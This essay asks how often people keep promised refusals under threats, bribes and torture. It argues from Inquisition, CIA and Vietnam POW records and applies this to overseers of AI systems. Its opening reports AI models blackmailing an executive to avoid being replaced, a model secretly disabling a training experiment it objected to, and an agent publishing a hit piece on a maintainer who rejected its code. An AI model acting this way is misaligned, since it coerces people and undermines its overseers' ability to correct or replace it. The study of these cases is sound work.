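# Whether people keep their refusals under extreme threats and bribes

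## The question and how to read the evidence

People who guard something valuable often promise in advance never to give way to threats or bribes. Soldiers make such promises about military secrets, bank managers about vaults, and governments about hostages. The same promise is now relevant to the overseers of AI systems, the people with authority to restrict, monitor or shut down such a system. Suppose an overseer has promised never to grant a system more access than it already has. A message arrives with a photograph of the overseer's daughter at her school gate and a demand for wider access by midnight. Or suppose the message instead offers forty million dollars for the access. The overseer made the promise sincerely, but at a time when it required no sacrifice. How often do people keep such promises when the stakes, meaning what they personally stand to gain by giving way or lose by refusing,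 are very large?

The sender of a threat or bribe might be a criminal, a foreign government or the AI system itself. Researchers have seen AI systems do parts of this, mostly in simulations. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a set of experiments from 2025, AI models handled the email of a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario so that gentler options looked hopeless. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 gets a perfect score on that test, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. But in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that newer models fail in other ways. One secretly disabled a training experiment after objecting to it. An AI agent with credit card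 details and an account on a labour-hire platform can also pay people as well as persuade them, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026).

In February 2026, Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used Python plotting library, rejected a code change from an autonomous AI agent because the project requires human involvement in new code. The agent then published an attack on Shambaugh's character, which Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh did not give way and calls the attack ineffectual, but thinks it would work today against the right person. The pressure was mild compared with a threat to someone's child. Some people argue that human guards must eventually give way to a capable enough AI system. Evidence about pressure that strong has to come from people whom other people threatened or tempted.

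### Why it matters whether guards hold out

The answer matters even to guards whom nobody has threatened yet. A no-negotiation policy is a rule of always refusing demands backed by threats or bribes. It is meant to make such demands pointless, which works only if would-be threateners expect the people under the rule to keep it.

Suppose a threatener would spend *c* on an attempt, would gain *G* if the guard gave way, and believes the chance of that is *p*. The attempt is worth making when *p* × *G* is greater than *c*, so a policy of refusing deters the threatener only if *p* is below *c*/*G*. If an attempt costs $1 million and the prize is worth $10 million, the threatener is deterred only if they believe the guard is more than 90% likely to refuse. For a $1 billion prize the threshold is 99.9%, so someone guarding something that valuable has to look almost perfectly reliable.

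Governments have long faced the problem of keeping refusals under threat. The United States, Israel and others have declared that they will not bargain with hostage-takers. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) modelled when a government would want to bind itself in this way. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) explains that the pledge can fail in this model because a government makes it before knowing whom the terrorists will seize. If they seize someone important enough, refusing does more harm than conceding, and the government regrets the pledge. The Reagan administration traded arms for American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists had taken at Maalot in 1974. Sandler and Arce add that a fanatical group may attack even when it fully believes the pledge, because it values the publicity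 or martyrdom that comes with failure.

Some evidence exists on whether no-concessions policies deter kidnapping, but it seems to conflict. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) describes RAND Corporation work from the early 1970s that found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and further kidnappings. Jenkins suggests that kidnappers may not know the policy, may not believe it, or may want something other than a concession. But *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) estimates that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. The RAND work compared policies, while Brandt and colleagues looked at actual concessions. Both results would make sense if kidnappers watch what governments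 do and discount what they announce, but that is my guess and would need to be tested.

### Refusals, threats and bribes

A refusal means declining a demand backed by a bribe or threat, after having committed in advance to do so. For example, a customs officer refuses if he has sworn to inspect every container and turns down money to skip one. The refusal rate is the share of people facing a given pressure who do not give in.

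Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make them, or someone they care about, worse off. For example, a gang tells a judge that her son will die unless she acquits, and she acquits. Kiener, in *Coercion*, also counts the direct use of force, but force alone can hold a prisoner down without making the prisoner speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's influential account, on which coercion occurs only if the target gives way. If the judge convicts despite the threat, the gang has only attempted coercion. Cases of coercion in Nozick's sense therefore include no refusals, so anyone measuring how often people refuse has to count attempts.

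A bribe is a benefit offered to someone in a position of trust for breaking that trust, such as a year's salary offered to a technician for copying a password. Bribes and threats differ in where refusal leaves the target relative to a baseline, the situation she would be in without the proposal. The technician stays at her baseline if she turns down a simple bribe but ends up worse off if she defies a threat. A proposal that combines a reward for compliance with harm for refusal counts as a threat on the encyclopedia's analysis.

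People can disagree about which baseline to use. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for a service. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat him. Nozick decides between the two by asking which baseline the slave would prefer. An interrogator who offers a tortured prisoner a night without pain is making the same kind of proposal, and it would be odd to count the prisoner's answer as a response to a bribe.

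Blackmail is a threat to reveal damaging information unless the target complies. In Anthropic's simulations, it took the form "Cancel the shutdown or your wife hears about the affair." *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of how training affects AI models, excludes cases in which a model passes private information to other people without making such a threat. By that test, the attack on Shambaugh was not blackmail, because the agent published its accusations without first offering to keep quiet.

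A precommitment is a step taken in advance to make a later refusal more likely or giving way impossible. For example, a time lock on a bank vault prevents the manager from opening the door for anyone until the set hour. A fallback rule is for when full refusal has already failed. In the code of conduct that NDU Press (2017) reprints, American troops promise to evade questions beyond name, rank, service number and date of birth "to the utmost of my ability". The wording leaves room for that ability to run out, but that article of the code has no instructions for what the prisoner should do next. One possible fallback rule is that the prisoner gives as little as possible and then tells the senior prisoner what they gave.

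### Declaring a refusal and removing the power to comply

The overseer in the opening example has only declared a refusal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains why a declaration may count for little and what could back it up. His central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

In one of Schelling's examples, a man wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Telling the seller that he won't pay more achieves nothing if the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he won't pay more is now true, and a seller who understands the bet can accept $16,000 or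 lose the sale. But Schelling also sees that the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

The bet makes giving way expensive but still possible. Schelling's example of an English law that punished people for paying off pirates worked the same way. Other devices remove the ability to give way. Schelling observes that a man could evade extortion by getting his assets legally impounded, or by breaking the hand he signs cheques with. With a secret ballot, the voter can still obey a threat but can't prove it, so punishing or rewarding the vote becomes useless. Schelling also notes that rotating watchmen, or assigning them in random pairs, limits bribery and protects the watchmen from threats.

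These devices deter only if the other side knows about them in time. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and locks. The sign mattered as much as the lock, because a robber who did not know this might still attack the driver. Schelling warns that being out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat does no good if the sender is already committed to it.

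A threat to the daughter may make the overseer break a promise never to grant access, but it cannot make the overseer grant access from an account that lacks the permission. The threatener may then turn to whoever can change the account's permissions, much as the seller turns to the third party in the bet.

States have mostly relied on declaring "red lines", or limits on what they will concede for captives. Weill (2014), in *Exodus*, argues that these have largely failed to restrain concessions and recommends rules about structure and procedure instead. Weill says no one had yet tried such rules, so the case for them rests more on the failure of red lines than on evidence that the rules work.

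### Why refusals are hard to count

Archives hold far more about people who gave way than about people who said no. A spy who sells secrets may leave behind an investigation and a trial, while an employee who ignores a recruiter's message usually leaves no record. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the people we can observe and all those who came under pressure. The invented numbers below assume that a security service knows of ten traitors, and the last column adds ten more whom it never caught.

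| People approached | Known traitors | Apparent refusal rate | Refusal rate with ten more traitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 200 | 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 99.95% | 99.9% |

The ten case files could be identical in every row. They might explain very well why those ten people betrayed their employers, but they would not show whether betrayal is the usual response or a rare one. Undetected cases matter a great deal in the top row and hardly at all in the bottom one.

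Real counts of approaches are rare. In October 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that over 20,000 people had been contacted through networking sites, as TechRadar's *MI5 claims Chinese spies are using LinkedIn to steal Western secrets* reports in its account of suspected Chinese espionage. This figure is an awkward denominator because a LinkedIn message is not the same as an offer of money for a secret. If only 200 of those people received such an offer, the middle row of the table would be the right one to use.

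Interrogation records pose a different problem, because a silent prisoner may know nothing. Suppose that out of 100 prisoners, 40 talk and 60 stay silent. The refusal rate looks like 60%. But if 40 of the silent prisoners knew nothing, only 60 prisoners had anything to withhold and 20 of them withheld it, so the rate is a third. Interrogators often could not tell which silent prisoners knew something, and later readers of their files are even less able to. Prisoners who know nothing may also invent something to stop the pain, and a clerk may then record them as having talked.

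The order in which people face pressure can also make refusal rates misleading. Interrogators commonly begin with questions and threats and save the worst methods for those who hold out. Suppose they threaten 100 prisoners and 70 talk, then they torture the remaining 30 and 15 of those talk. The refusal rate is 30% under threats and 50% under torture. This doesn't show that torture is easier to resist, because the prisoners who were tortured had already proved unusually stubborn. Only 15 of the original 100 held out to the end, and these figures can't show how many would have talked if the interrogators had begun by torturing all 100. Recruiters and bribers can lower the refusal rate by approaching people who already look indebted, resentful or frightened.

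Full refusal means that the threatener or briber gets nothing. Full compliance means that they get what they demanded, when they demanded it. Partial or delayed yielding is anything in between, such as a prisoner who holds out for two days and then gives an address that his friends have left, or an official who takes the money and does half of what it was meant to buy. A record of only whether someone "talked" groups that prisoner with one who named everybody in the first hour. Only full refusals belong in the refusal rate, but partial yielding needs its own count wherever the sources allow one, because the harm it does depends so much on what is being guarded. Two days' delay can save a network of people who are able to move house. It helps much less when an overseer is guarding access that nobody can take back once it is granted, unless a colleague uses the two days to step in.

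## Torture records that count how many people talked

Very few records of torture give both the number of prisoners tortured and the number who then gave way. The best known come from the Spanish Inquisition in Toledo, the American army in the Philippines, survivors of Saddam Hussein's prisons and the CIA's secret detention sites. The table lists their figures as reported, without any correction.

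| Record | People tortured | Counted as giving way | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo, 1575–1610 | 123 | 29% gave the court evidence | 71% |
| Philippines, 1899–1902 | Unknown | About two-thirds revealed weapons | About one-third |
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 31 active opponents of the regime | 12 said they gave accurate information | 61% |
| CIA, 2002–2007 | 39 | 32 contributed to at least one intelligence report | 18% |

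The percentages in the last column, which run from 18% to 71%, can't be read as refusal rates, because the record-keepers defined giving in differently and three of the four groups probably include prisoners who had nothing to reveal.

### The Inquisition in Toledo

The Toledo figures come from a single manuscript covering 1,046 cases that the city's tribunal of the Spanish Inquisition heard between 1575 and 1610. The tribunal tried people for offences against the Catholic faith and wanted suspects to confess and name others. It tortured 123 of the 1,046, according to Hassner (2022), in *Stop Trying to Convince Americans that Torture Doesn’t Work*. Of those 123, 29% collaborated, while 42% of the people it did not torture gave evidence that the court considered useful. In some other accounts, these are the percentages who "confessed guilt", which is narrower than giving useful evidence.

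Hassner, a political scientist, explains that the inquisitors questioned people first and tortured only the most stubborn. The fact that a lower percentage of tortured people talked therefore doesn't show that torture makes people less likely to talk.

About 388 suspects gave useful evidence without torture, about 36 gave it under torture, and 87 held out under torture. The remaining 535 or so gave nothing useful, and the court never tortured them. Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020) quotes the abstract of Hassner's longer study, which describes an Inquisition "willing to torment all who it deemed as withholding evidence". So the inquisitors had presumably decided that most of the 535 were hiding nothing.

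This leaves two ways to calculate a refusal rate. Of the 123 people the court tortured, 87 refused, or 71%. Including the 388 who cooperated earlier, 87 of 511 refused, or 17%. For people who had decided to stay silent, 17% is probably too low, because many of the 388 may never have meant to protect anyone. But 71% is probably too high, because some people who meant to stay silent will have given way during questioning and so were never tortured.

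The Inquisition's rules also reduced the number of confessions. They forbade torturers to kill or maim, and a confession counted only if the prisoner confirmed it at least a day later, outside the torture chamber. Torturers without those limits might have got more than 29% of the prisoners to talk.

Some of the 87 must have stayed silent because they had nothing to confess. If 40 of them knew nothing, the refusal rate among the rest of the 123 would be 57%. It would fall to 50% only if 51 of the 87 had known nothing. Some of the 36 who talked may also have been innocent. If ten of them were inventing crimes to end the pain, excluding them too would raise the rate from 57% to 64%.

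### Filipino prisoners

During the Philippine War, American soldiers forced water into prisoners to find out where insurgents had hidden their weapons. Hassner reports that about two-thirds of these prisoners revealed weapons caches, but doesn't say how many prisoners there were. The figure comes from testimony before a Senate committee that investigated the war in 1902, and it looks more like a witness's estimate than a count.

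A few soldiers described particular cases, in which some prisoners gave information and others gave none or a false lead. *MORE OF WATER CURE*, a newspaper report from May 1902, summarises the Senate testimony of a Private Evans, who had seen soldiers use the method on two insurgents and get information about arms. In *SNOW, OCTOBER 13, 1902* (1902), a transcript of testimony, a soldier recalled a prisoner who heard a pistol shot, thought it had hit him, and promised to show the soldiers some rifles. He led them out of town and then said he didn't know where any rifles were. A second prisoner, a former town official, gave no information. *WATER CURE INSTANCES* reports a statement that two veterans sent to Senator Lodge about three men on whom their company had used the method. One of the three refused to say where the insurgents kept their guns. These seven cases are too few to test the two-thirds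 figure.

The two-thirds may also include people who never intended to refuse. William Howard Taft, who headed the civil government of the islands, said that some Filipinos wanted to talk and asked to be tortured first as an excuse, according to Bulatlat's *The Water Cure* (2008). An informer was presumably safer if he could show his neighbours that the Americans had forced him to talk, and soldiers would have counted him as someone who broke under torture.

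The committee was also biased in how it collected evidence. Khoshbin's study of its proceedings argues that its pro-war members chose witnesses selectively and coached them to give particular testimony. Senators who wanted to defend the army had some reason to prefer witnesses who said the method got results. The army's own trials had a similar weakness. When it tried an officer named Glenn over the water cure, it moved the court-martial from San Francisco to the Philippines, across the Pacific from the witnesses accusing him.

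Prisoners who knew of no weapons distort the figure in the other direction, because they could be counted as refusing. Among those who did know, fewer than a third may have refused. The Philippine figure is more reliable than the other three in one way, because soldiers could check a prisoner's story by looking for the rifles, and an invented cache would not have fooled them for long.

### Iraqi survivors

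Einolf (2022), in *How Torture Fails*, examined the testimony of 57 people whom Saddam Hussein's regime had tortured. Most said they had neither confessed nor given any information. Thirty-one said they really had acted against the regime, and 12 of those (39%) said they had given accurate information under torture. Hassner gives this figure as 42%, which would be 13 people.

This record accounts for innocence better than the others do, because it separates the people who had something to tell from those who didn't. Some of the other 19 may have lied to their interrogators instead of staying silent, but a lie still withholds the secret, so it makes sense to count them as refusing.

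The 61% figure depends entirely on what survivors chose to say. Someone who gave up his friends has good reason to deny it later or to avoid researchers. The regime also relied on confessions to convict prisoners, so those who confessed may have been more likely to die in custody and never testify. Both effects would make the figure too high. Deaths could also make it too low, if the torturers killed some of the people who refused to the end.

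The survivors' reasons for refusing are at least as informative as the percentage. They knew that a confession would convict them, and they expected that talking would only bring more torture. Put in simple terms, suppose that a prisoner counts further torture as a harm of size *P* and giving up the secret as a harm of size *V*. Torture stops with probability *a* if he talks and *b* if he stays silent. Talking leaves him better off only when

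(*a* − *b*) × *P* > *V*.

If talking raises a prisoner's chance of relief from 20% to 30%, he gains by talking only if further torture is more than ten times as bad for him as the betrayal. The Iraqi survivors believed that talking would make things worse, so no amount of pain gave them a reason to talk. A person in agony may not be reasoning at all, but some of the refusals in Iraq probably reflect the torturers' failure to offer a way out. People will probably refuse less often when they believe that whoever is threatening them will stop once they comply.

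### CIA detainees

The CIA figure comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee's staff used the agency's own records to identify 39 detainees who had undergone what the CIA called enhanced interrogation techniques. Seven of them produced no intelligence while in CIA custody, meaning that the agency circulated no intelligence reports based on information from them, according to a note to the finding.

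By that measure the other 32 gave way, but one report is a very low threshold. *Torturing Without a Parachute* (Schiemann and Pérez-Sales, 2018) describes a detainee named Arsala Khan, whom the CIA kept awake until he hallucinated that its dogs were killing his family. His torture produced only one intelligence report, which included what he said while hallucinating. He therefore counts among the 32, as does Khalid Shaykh Mohammad, an al-Qaeda leader whom the CIA waterboarded at least 183 times. The committee found that Mohammad's reporting included significant fabrications, and the CIA still believed he was withholding information after it had stopped using the techniques on him. Both men talked, but neither case shows a prisoner giving his interrogators what they most wanted.

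Some detainees had also talked before the CIA used the techniques on them. Hassan Ghul provided substantial information beforehand, including about a man who worked for Osama bin Laden. The count covers a detainee's whole time in custody, so someone who gave intelligence freely on the first day is among the 32 even if he gave none under torture.

On the other hand, the seven who produced nothing may have had no information to give. The committee found that the CIA had wrongly held at least 26 of its 119 detainees, or 22%. If the same share applied to the 39, eight or nine of them were wrongly held, enough to account for all seven. The 18% is therefore a poor estimate of the refusal rate, which would be close to zero if all seven knew nothing and the other 32 had told everything, and far higher if men like Mohammad had withheld what mattered.

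The CIA's 18% is also hard to compare with the 71% from Toledo. The inquisitors tortured only people who had already refused to cooperate, whereas the CIA usually began its techniques as soon as a detainee arrived. The committee found that the records did not support the agency's assurances that it had started gently and escalated only when necessary. So the 39 detainees probably include some who would have answered ordinary questions, which would lower the share who refused regardless of what the interrogators did.

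Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture* explains that the CIA and the committee's minority disputed some of the findings. John Brennan, then the CIA's director, called it "unknowable" whether the techniques had produced vital intelligence. The dispute is mostly about how valuable the intelligence was, and it has less bearing on how many of the 39 produced none.

### Whether everyone breaks and whether torture never works

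Two popular claims about torture are that everyone breaks eventually and that torture never works. People who believe the first often also believe that people break quickly. In Hassner's survey of 1,031 American adults, 67% thought that waterboarding a suspect would yield intelligence within minutes or hours. Hassner concludes from research on recent American practice that it takes weeks or months.

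The records from Toledo and Iraq each make it unlikely that "everyone breaks", in the strict sense that nobody who knows a secret can keep it under torture. If that were true, all 87 of the silent prisoners in Toledo must have known nothing, and all 19 of the opponents in Iraq who denied giving accurate information must have lied about it later or had nothing that the regime wanted. The political scientist Darius Rejali also reports that the Gestapo tortured the leaders of several national resistance movements, who plainly knew a great deal, and that most of them did not break.

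These torturers may have stopped too soon. Many people who have endured torture, including American prisoners in Vietnam, think that anyone would eventually give way. This claim is hard to test, because its defenders can say of any silent prisoner that he had not yet suffered enough. It may also matter less in practice than it seems to. If a secret is useful to the torturers only during the first week, a prisoner who would have broken in the sixth week has still protected it.

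The claim that torture never works is easier to refute, because one true and useful disclosure is enough. Several of the disclosures about weapons caches in the Philippines were probably true and useful. Twelve Iraqi opponents say they gave accurate information, even though admitting this reflected badly on them.

The CIA's record is weaker evidence against the claim. Pfiffner (2011) reports that Bush administration officials said coercion had saved American lives, while veteran interrogators called it counterproductive. The Senate committee reviewed 20 of the successes that the CIA cited most often and found the CIA's account of each one wrong in fundamental respects. In some, nothing a detainee had said was connected to the success. In the others, the agency already had the information from elsewhere or had got it from the detainee before using coercion. But the committee was asking whether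 torture had produced intelligence that the CIA could not otherwise have had. A prisoner who confirms under torture what his interrogators already know has still given way.

### Whether people who talk tell the truth

Hassner and the critics of torture agree that some prisoners talk, and disagree more about how much of what they say is true. Hassner's main evidence is that people tortured by the Inquisition named the same people, places, religious practices and events as those it had not tortured. Even so, the inquisitors were sceptical of testimony given under torture, and Hassner concludes that quick, improvised torture does not produce reliable intelligence. In *Intelligence and Interrogation*, a page summarising this research, Hassner calls the information from torture "often modest and often misleading".

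Schiemann (2017), in *Tortured Logic*, uses a game-theoretic model to argue that torture doesn't reliably produce information. The interrogator in the model doesn't know which of three types of detainee he faces. A cooperative detainee has information and will give it up under threat, a resistant one has information and never gives it up, and an innocent one has none but will say whatever might end the torture. The detainee doesn't know whether the interrogator will stop once he has talked. Their beliefs and choices can combine to produce eight outcomes. Only two yield full information, and in both the interrogator also tortures an innocent person.

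An innocent man can't tell an interrogator the address of a safe house, but he can say yes if she asks, "The safe house is at 10 Maple Lane, isn't it?" A guilty man can also say yes, even if he knows that the house is somewhere else. In both cases, the interrogator may mistake agreement with her guess for confirmation. This could weaken Hassner's evidence from matching testimony. If the inquisitors suggested the same names to everyone they questioned, the answers would match whether or not they were true.

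In the model, Schiemann assumes that resistant detainees never talk but does not specify how common they are, so the model cannot provide a refusal rate. It gives reasons to distrust what prisoners say under torture, but it does not show that most of them keep their secrets.

The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara argues that torture is unlikely to help people recall events and may destroy the memories that the interrogator wants. A prisoner who has completely stopped resisting can therefore still answer wrongly, and an interrogator who checks his answers will think that he is resisting. Counts can also be badly distorted when many of the prisoners are innocent. Schiemann cites Rejali's most charitable estimate for the French campaign in Algiers, that the French arrested 15 innocent people for every insurgent. If they had tortured people in that proportion, and every insurgent had talked while every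 innocent person stayed silent, the apparent refusal rate would have been 94%.

But innocent people do not reliably stay silent. Soyer (2017) describes trials in Alicante and Valencia in 1539 and 1540 in which the authorities accused converts from Judaism and their descendants of sacrilege. The trials collapsed when more than forty defendants took back confessions they had made after torture. Some of them may have been guilty. But anyone who had counted the confessions before the retractions would have recorded all of these defendants as broken, and many of them may have had no secret to give up.

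Bloche (2017), in *Toward a Science of Torture?*, takes neither side. He argues that both sides have relied on anecdotes and that science can't settle the question, because a rigorous comparison of interrogation with and without torture would be impossible to run and plainly unethical. Schiemann and Pérez-Sales reply that this sets the standard of proof too high, since by the same standard nobody could say that parachutes work without a randomised trial. Bloche seems right that these records can't show whether torture gets more out of people than other methods do. Measuring a refusal rate doesn't require that comparison, but it does require knowing which prisoners had the information, and only the Iraqi testimony comes close to providing that.

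The unreliability of torture protects a secret less when the torturer can easily check the answer. A prisoner who names the wrong accomplice may mislead his captors for days. The man who promised to show American soldiers some rifles gained the time it took to walk out of town and back. Passwords and safe combinations are much easier to check. A guard who gives a false one gains only the time it takes to try it, unless a wrong attempt locks the system.

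## Prisoners backed by a group

Historians know little about what the prisoners in these torture records had promised their comrades, but much more about the American airmen whom North Vietnam held between 1964 and 1973. The airmen had a written code of what to refuse, senior officers who adapted it in prison, and a way of communicating through walls. Most of them gave in at some point and then went back to refusing. In a refusal rate, a prisoner counts as broken from his first answer, even if he later refuses again.

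### The Korean War and the Code of Conduct

The airmen's code came out of the Korean War, in which the enemy captured 7,190 Americans. Of these, 2,730 died in the prison camps. Many of the others signed or wrote something for their captors, and 21 chose to stay with the Communists. The Secretary of Defense appointed the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War to work out what future prisoners should do. According to its report, *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955), 4,428 prisoners came home. Investigators questioned the conduct of 565 of them, then cleared 373 or dropped their cases. That left at most 192, or one in 23 of those who came home, whom the authorities could charge with serious offences against their comrades or their country.

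Not all of the other 96% refused. The services court-martialled nobody whose case showed evidence of duress, so the 192 are mainly men suspected of helping the enemy without being forced to. The committee found that only a handful of prisoners stayed completely silent under military interrogation, and that nearly all gave more than their name, rank, service number and date of birth. The captors put 78 men under duress to confess to germ warfare; 38 signed and 40 (51%) did not. The refusal rate in Korea therefore ranges from near zero to 96%, depending on what counts as refusing.

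The committee blamed much of the misconduct on the collapse of leadership. The captors separated officers from their men, removed anyone who emerged as a natural leader, and put cooperative prisoners in charge. Informers gave away escape plans. In some camps men hoarded food and tobacco while bullies preyed on the sick. The committee reported that soldiers who had served together for years did better. They washed and nursed one another, and the enemy got little out of them. The committee gave no numbers to support this comparison, and such soldiers may also have been better trained.

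The committee also heard very different ideas about what to ask of prisoners. Traditionalists wanted an absolute rule of name, rank, number and date of birth, which some called the Spartan code. A magazine writer wanted to let prisoners sign anything, and to have the United States announce that all such confessions were void because captors had forced them. Most policies against threats try to lower *p*, the chance that the target gives way, but this one would lower *G*, the value of a signature to the captor. A signature could still hurt the prisoner even if nobody at home believed it, because the Soviet bloc had reserved the right to deny the protection of the Geneva Conventions to prisoners convicted of war crimes, and a signed confession could help to convict them.

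The committee chose something in between. A prisoner should begin by giving only his name, rank, number and date of birth. If interrogators forced him to say more, he should fall back to "successive positions" and hold the last one to the end, giving up no vital military information and never turning on his country or comrades. Little of this fallback rule survived in the six short articles that President Eisenhower issued in August 1955. Under the fifth article, a prisoner was "bound to give only" the four facts and should evade other questions as best he could.

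The services then taught the articles differently. The Air Force gave its men some latitude under interrogation, while the Navy and Marine Corps read the Code strictly, according to *The Battle Behind Bars* (Rochester, 2010), a history of the navy and marine prisoners. The Army's classes were still mostly memorisation twenty years later. *U.S. Army Code of Conduct Training* (Moakley, 1976) describes a training film that assumed interrogators would accept a prisoner's four facts as his final answer. James Stockdale, a navy commander who became one of the prisoners' leaders in Hanoi, had spent a week in a mock prison camp. He found it realistic, but it left him with the false impression that jailers give up after a month or two on anyone who holds out.

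### Torture in Hanoi

For about the first year, the guards in Hanoi mostly used only threats and slaps. *Honor Bound* (Rochester and Kiley, 1998), the Pentagon's history of the prisoners, found no documented case of outright torture in the North before late October 1965. That month the guards found a list of resistance policies from Robinson Risner, a senior air force officer, and realised how well the Americans had organised themselves.

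Rodney Knutson, a navy lieutenant who had just been shot down, was the first prisoner treated this way. When he refused to give more than his name and serial number, guards locked his ankles in straps, bound his arms until they lost circulation, denied him food and water, and beat him until they had broken his nose and several teeth. He still said nothing. They then tied his elbows behind his back and hoisted him by a rope run through a ceiling hook, and he agreed to talk. He told them he had been flying an F-4, which they already knew. When they wanted more, he said he looked after the swimming pool on his aircraft carrier and that his father was a chicken farmer in Farm District No. 1.

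Returning prisoners estimated that 95% of them had been tortured. Rochester applies this figure only to men captured before 1970, because treatment improved in the autumn of 1969. James Mulligan, another navy commander, testified that the North Vietnamese got statements from 80% of the American prisoners over the whole war. Both figures are estimates, and the second is one man's. Dividing one by the other would not give a refusal rate, because they cover different groups and some men may have made statements without being tortured. But if Mulligan was about right, at most one prisoner in five never made a statement, and some of those were captured too late to face the worst treatment.

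Former prisoners had reasons to make their record look good. The historian Craig Howes argues that senior officers shaped an "official story" in which nearly everyone resisted to the limit. Rochester and Kiley think Howes underrates the terror of captivity, but they agree that memoirs play down embarrassing episodes. Still, the story hardly flatters anyone on the central point, because the leaders themselves admitted that they had given way. John Flynn, the highest-ranking of them, said his captors had brought him to the point where he would have shot his own mother if they had asked.

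Repetition probably explains a good deal of this. Konrad Trautman, an air force captain, went through the rope torture a dozen times. A man with an 80% chance of holding out each time would have about a 7% chance (0.8^12) of holding out all twelve times. Even with a 95% chance each time, he would have a 46% chance of giving way at least once. This calculation assumes that the sessions were independent, but real sessions affected later ones, mostly in the interrogators' favour. The interrogators used each concession to get the next one, a process Stockdale compared to the ratchet on a car jack.

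### What to do after giving way

Hugh Stafford, a navy lieutenant commander, answered questions under torture soon after his capture. On his fourth day in Hanoi, believing that he had violated the Code, he tried to hang himself. The noose failed, and he later became a valued deputy to the senior officer in his camp. The prisoners had nearly lost one of their better leaders because the rule did not say what to do after breaking it.

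Between 1965 and 1967, the senior prisoners worked out the missing steps. Prisoners were to resist up to the point of permanent injury or losing their minds, then use deceit and give as little as possible. How much they were to endure depended on what the captors wanted. Jeremiah Denton, who was stricter than Stockdale, told his men to die rather than write anything classified. If the captors demanded a life story, the men were to take torture first and then write something "harmless and ludicrous". Afterwards they were not to despair but to return to the hard line as soon as they could. The captors usually paused after a torture session, and prisoners were to use that time to recover enough strength to make them start the torture again.

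Stockdale added five rules in early 1967 under the initials BACK US. Prisoners were not to bow in public, make broadcasts or recordings, admit to "crimes", or "kiss" the Vietnamese goodbye by thanking them on release. The last two letters stood for "unity over self". He also ordered men to hold out for a week in leg irons before agreeing to read propaganda over the camp radio, a common demand. He gave this order after Alan Brudno, an air force officer, mocked a script by mispronouncing it. Stockdale admired the performance but worried that less able men would try the same thing and end up helping the enemy.

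Making interrogators work for each statement makes sense even if every prisoner eventually gives one. A team that can work on two prisoners at a time would need 30 hours to get statements from 60 men if each held out for an hour, but 30 weeks if each held out for a week. In the second case, the first men would have recovered long before the last ones gave in. The leaders reasoned in much this way. They expected a shared standard to use up their captors' time and staff while new prisoners lengthened the queue. The scheme depends on most prisoners following it, because interrogators who can get what they want from the few who give in quickly have no need to spend weeks on the others.

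The rules also had to be specific. Stockdale thought it was an insult to tell men to do their best and decide for themselves, and wrote that they "demanded to be told exactly what to take torture for". Without such guidance, the prisoners' refusal to bow didn't last. In late 1965, officials at a Hanoi prison that the Americans called the Zoo withheld food from anyone who refused. The men in different buildings had no common plan, and by December all of them were bowing. Denton and Stockdale later chose to give a perfunctory nod and save their strength for more important things.

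Some prisoners tried to make compliance impossible, like Schelling's man who breaks the hand he signs cheques with. When the North Vietnamese wanted to film Stockdale, he cut his hair and scalp. They fetched a hat, so he battered his own face until he was unfit to film, and kept the bruises fresh with his fists. Risner gargled with dissolved soap, hoping the lye would ruin his voice before he had to record a news broadcast. It left his mouth raw, but he could still speak, so he read the script badly in a German accent. James Connell, a navy lieutenant, pretended to have a disability that kept him from writing. This protected him until the guards found out and beat him brutally, and he died in captivity.

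The French Resistance used a simpler fallback rule. Its networks commonly asked captured members to hold out for about two days, and some asked for only one, so that colleagues could change addresses, move papers and cancel meetings. After that, the prisoner was allowed to talk, ideally about things that no longer mattered. A goal of 48 hours is easier to believe in than a promise never to speak, and a prisoner who reaches it has kept his word even if he breaks on the third day. But the rule only works if the others notice the arrest and act on it, and if the secrets go out of date.

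Some secrets last longer than that. The Germans captured the historian Marc Bloch, a Resistance leader in Lyon, on 8 March 1944, tortured him, and shot him on 16 June. A leader who knows a movement's members and organisation still has plenty to protect on most of those hundred days. In Hanoi, a time limit would have been of little use against demands for propaganda, because a filmed confession was about as useful to North Vietnam in the third month as on the third day. The senior prisoners therefore tried to make each statement slow to extract and poor in quality. Nels Tanner and Ross Terry, two navy airmen, "confessed" under torture that Lieutenant Commander Ben Casey and Lieutenant Clark Kent had refused to fly their missions. The North Vietnamese had them repeat it on television before learning that Casey was a fictional doctor and Kent was Superman. Tanner then spent 123 days in irons.

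### The tap code and isolation

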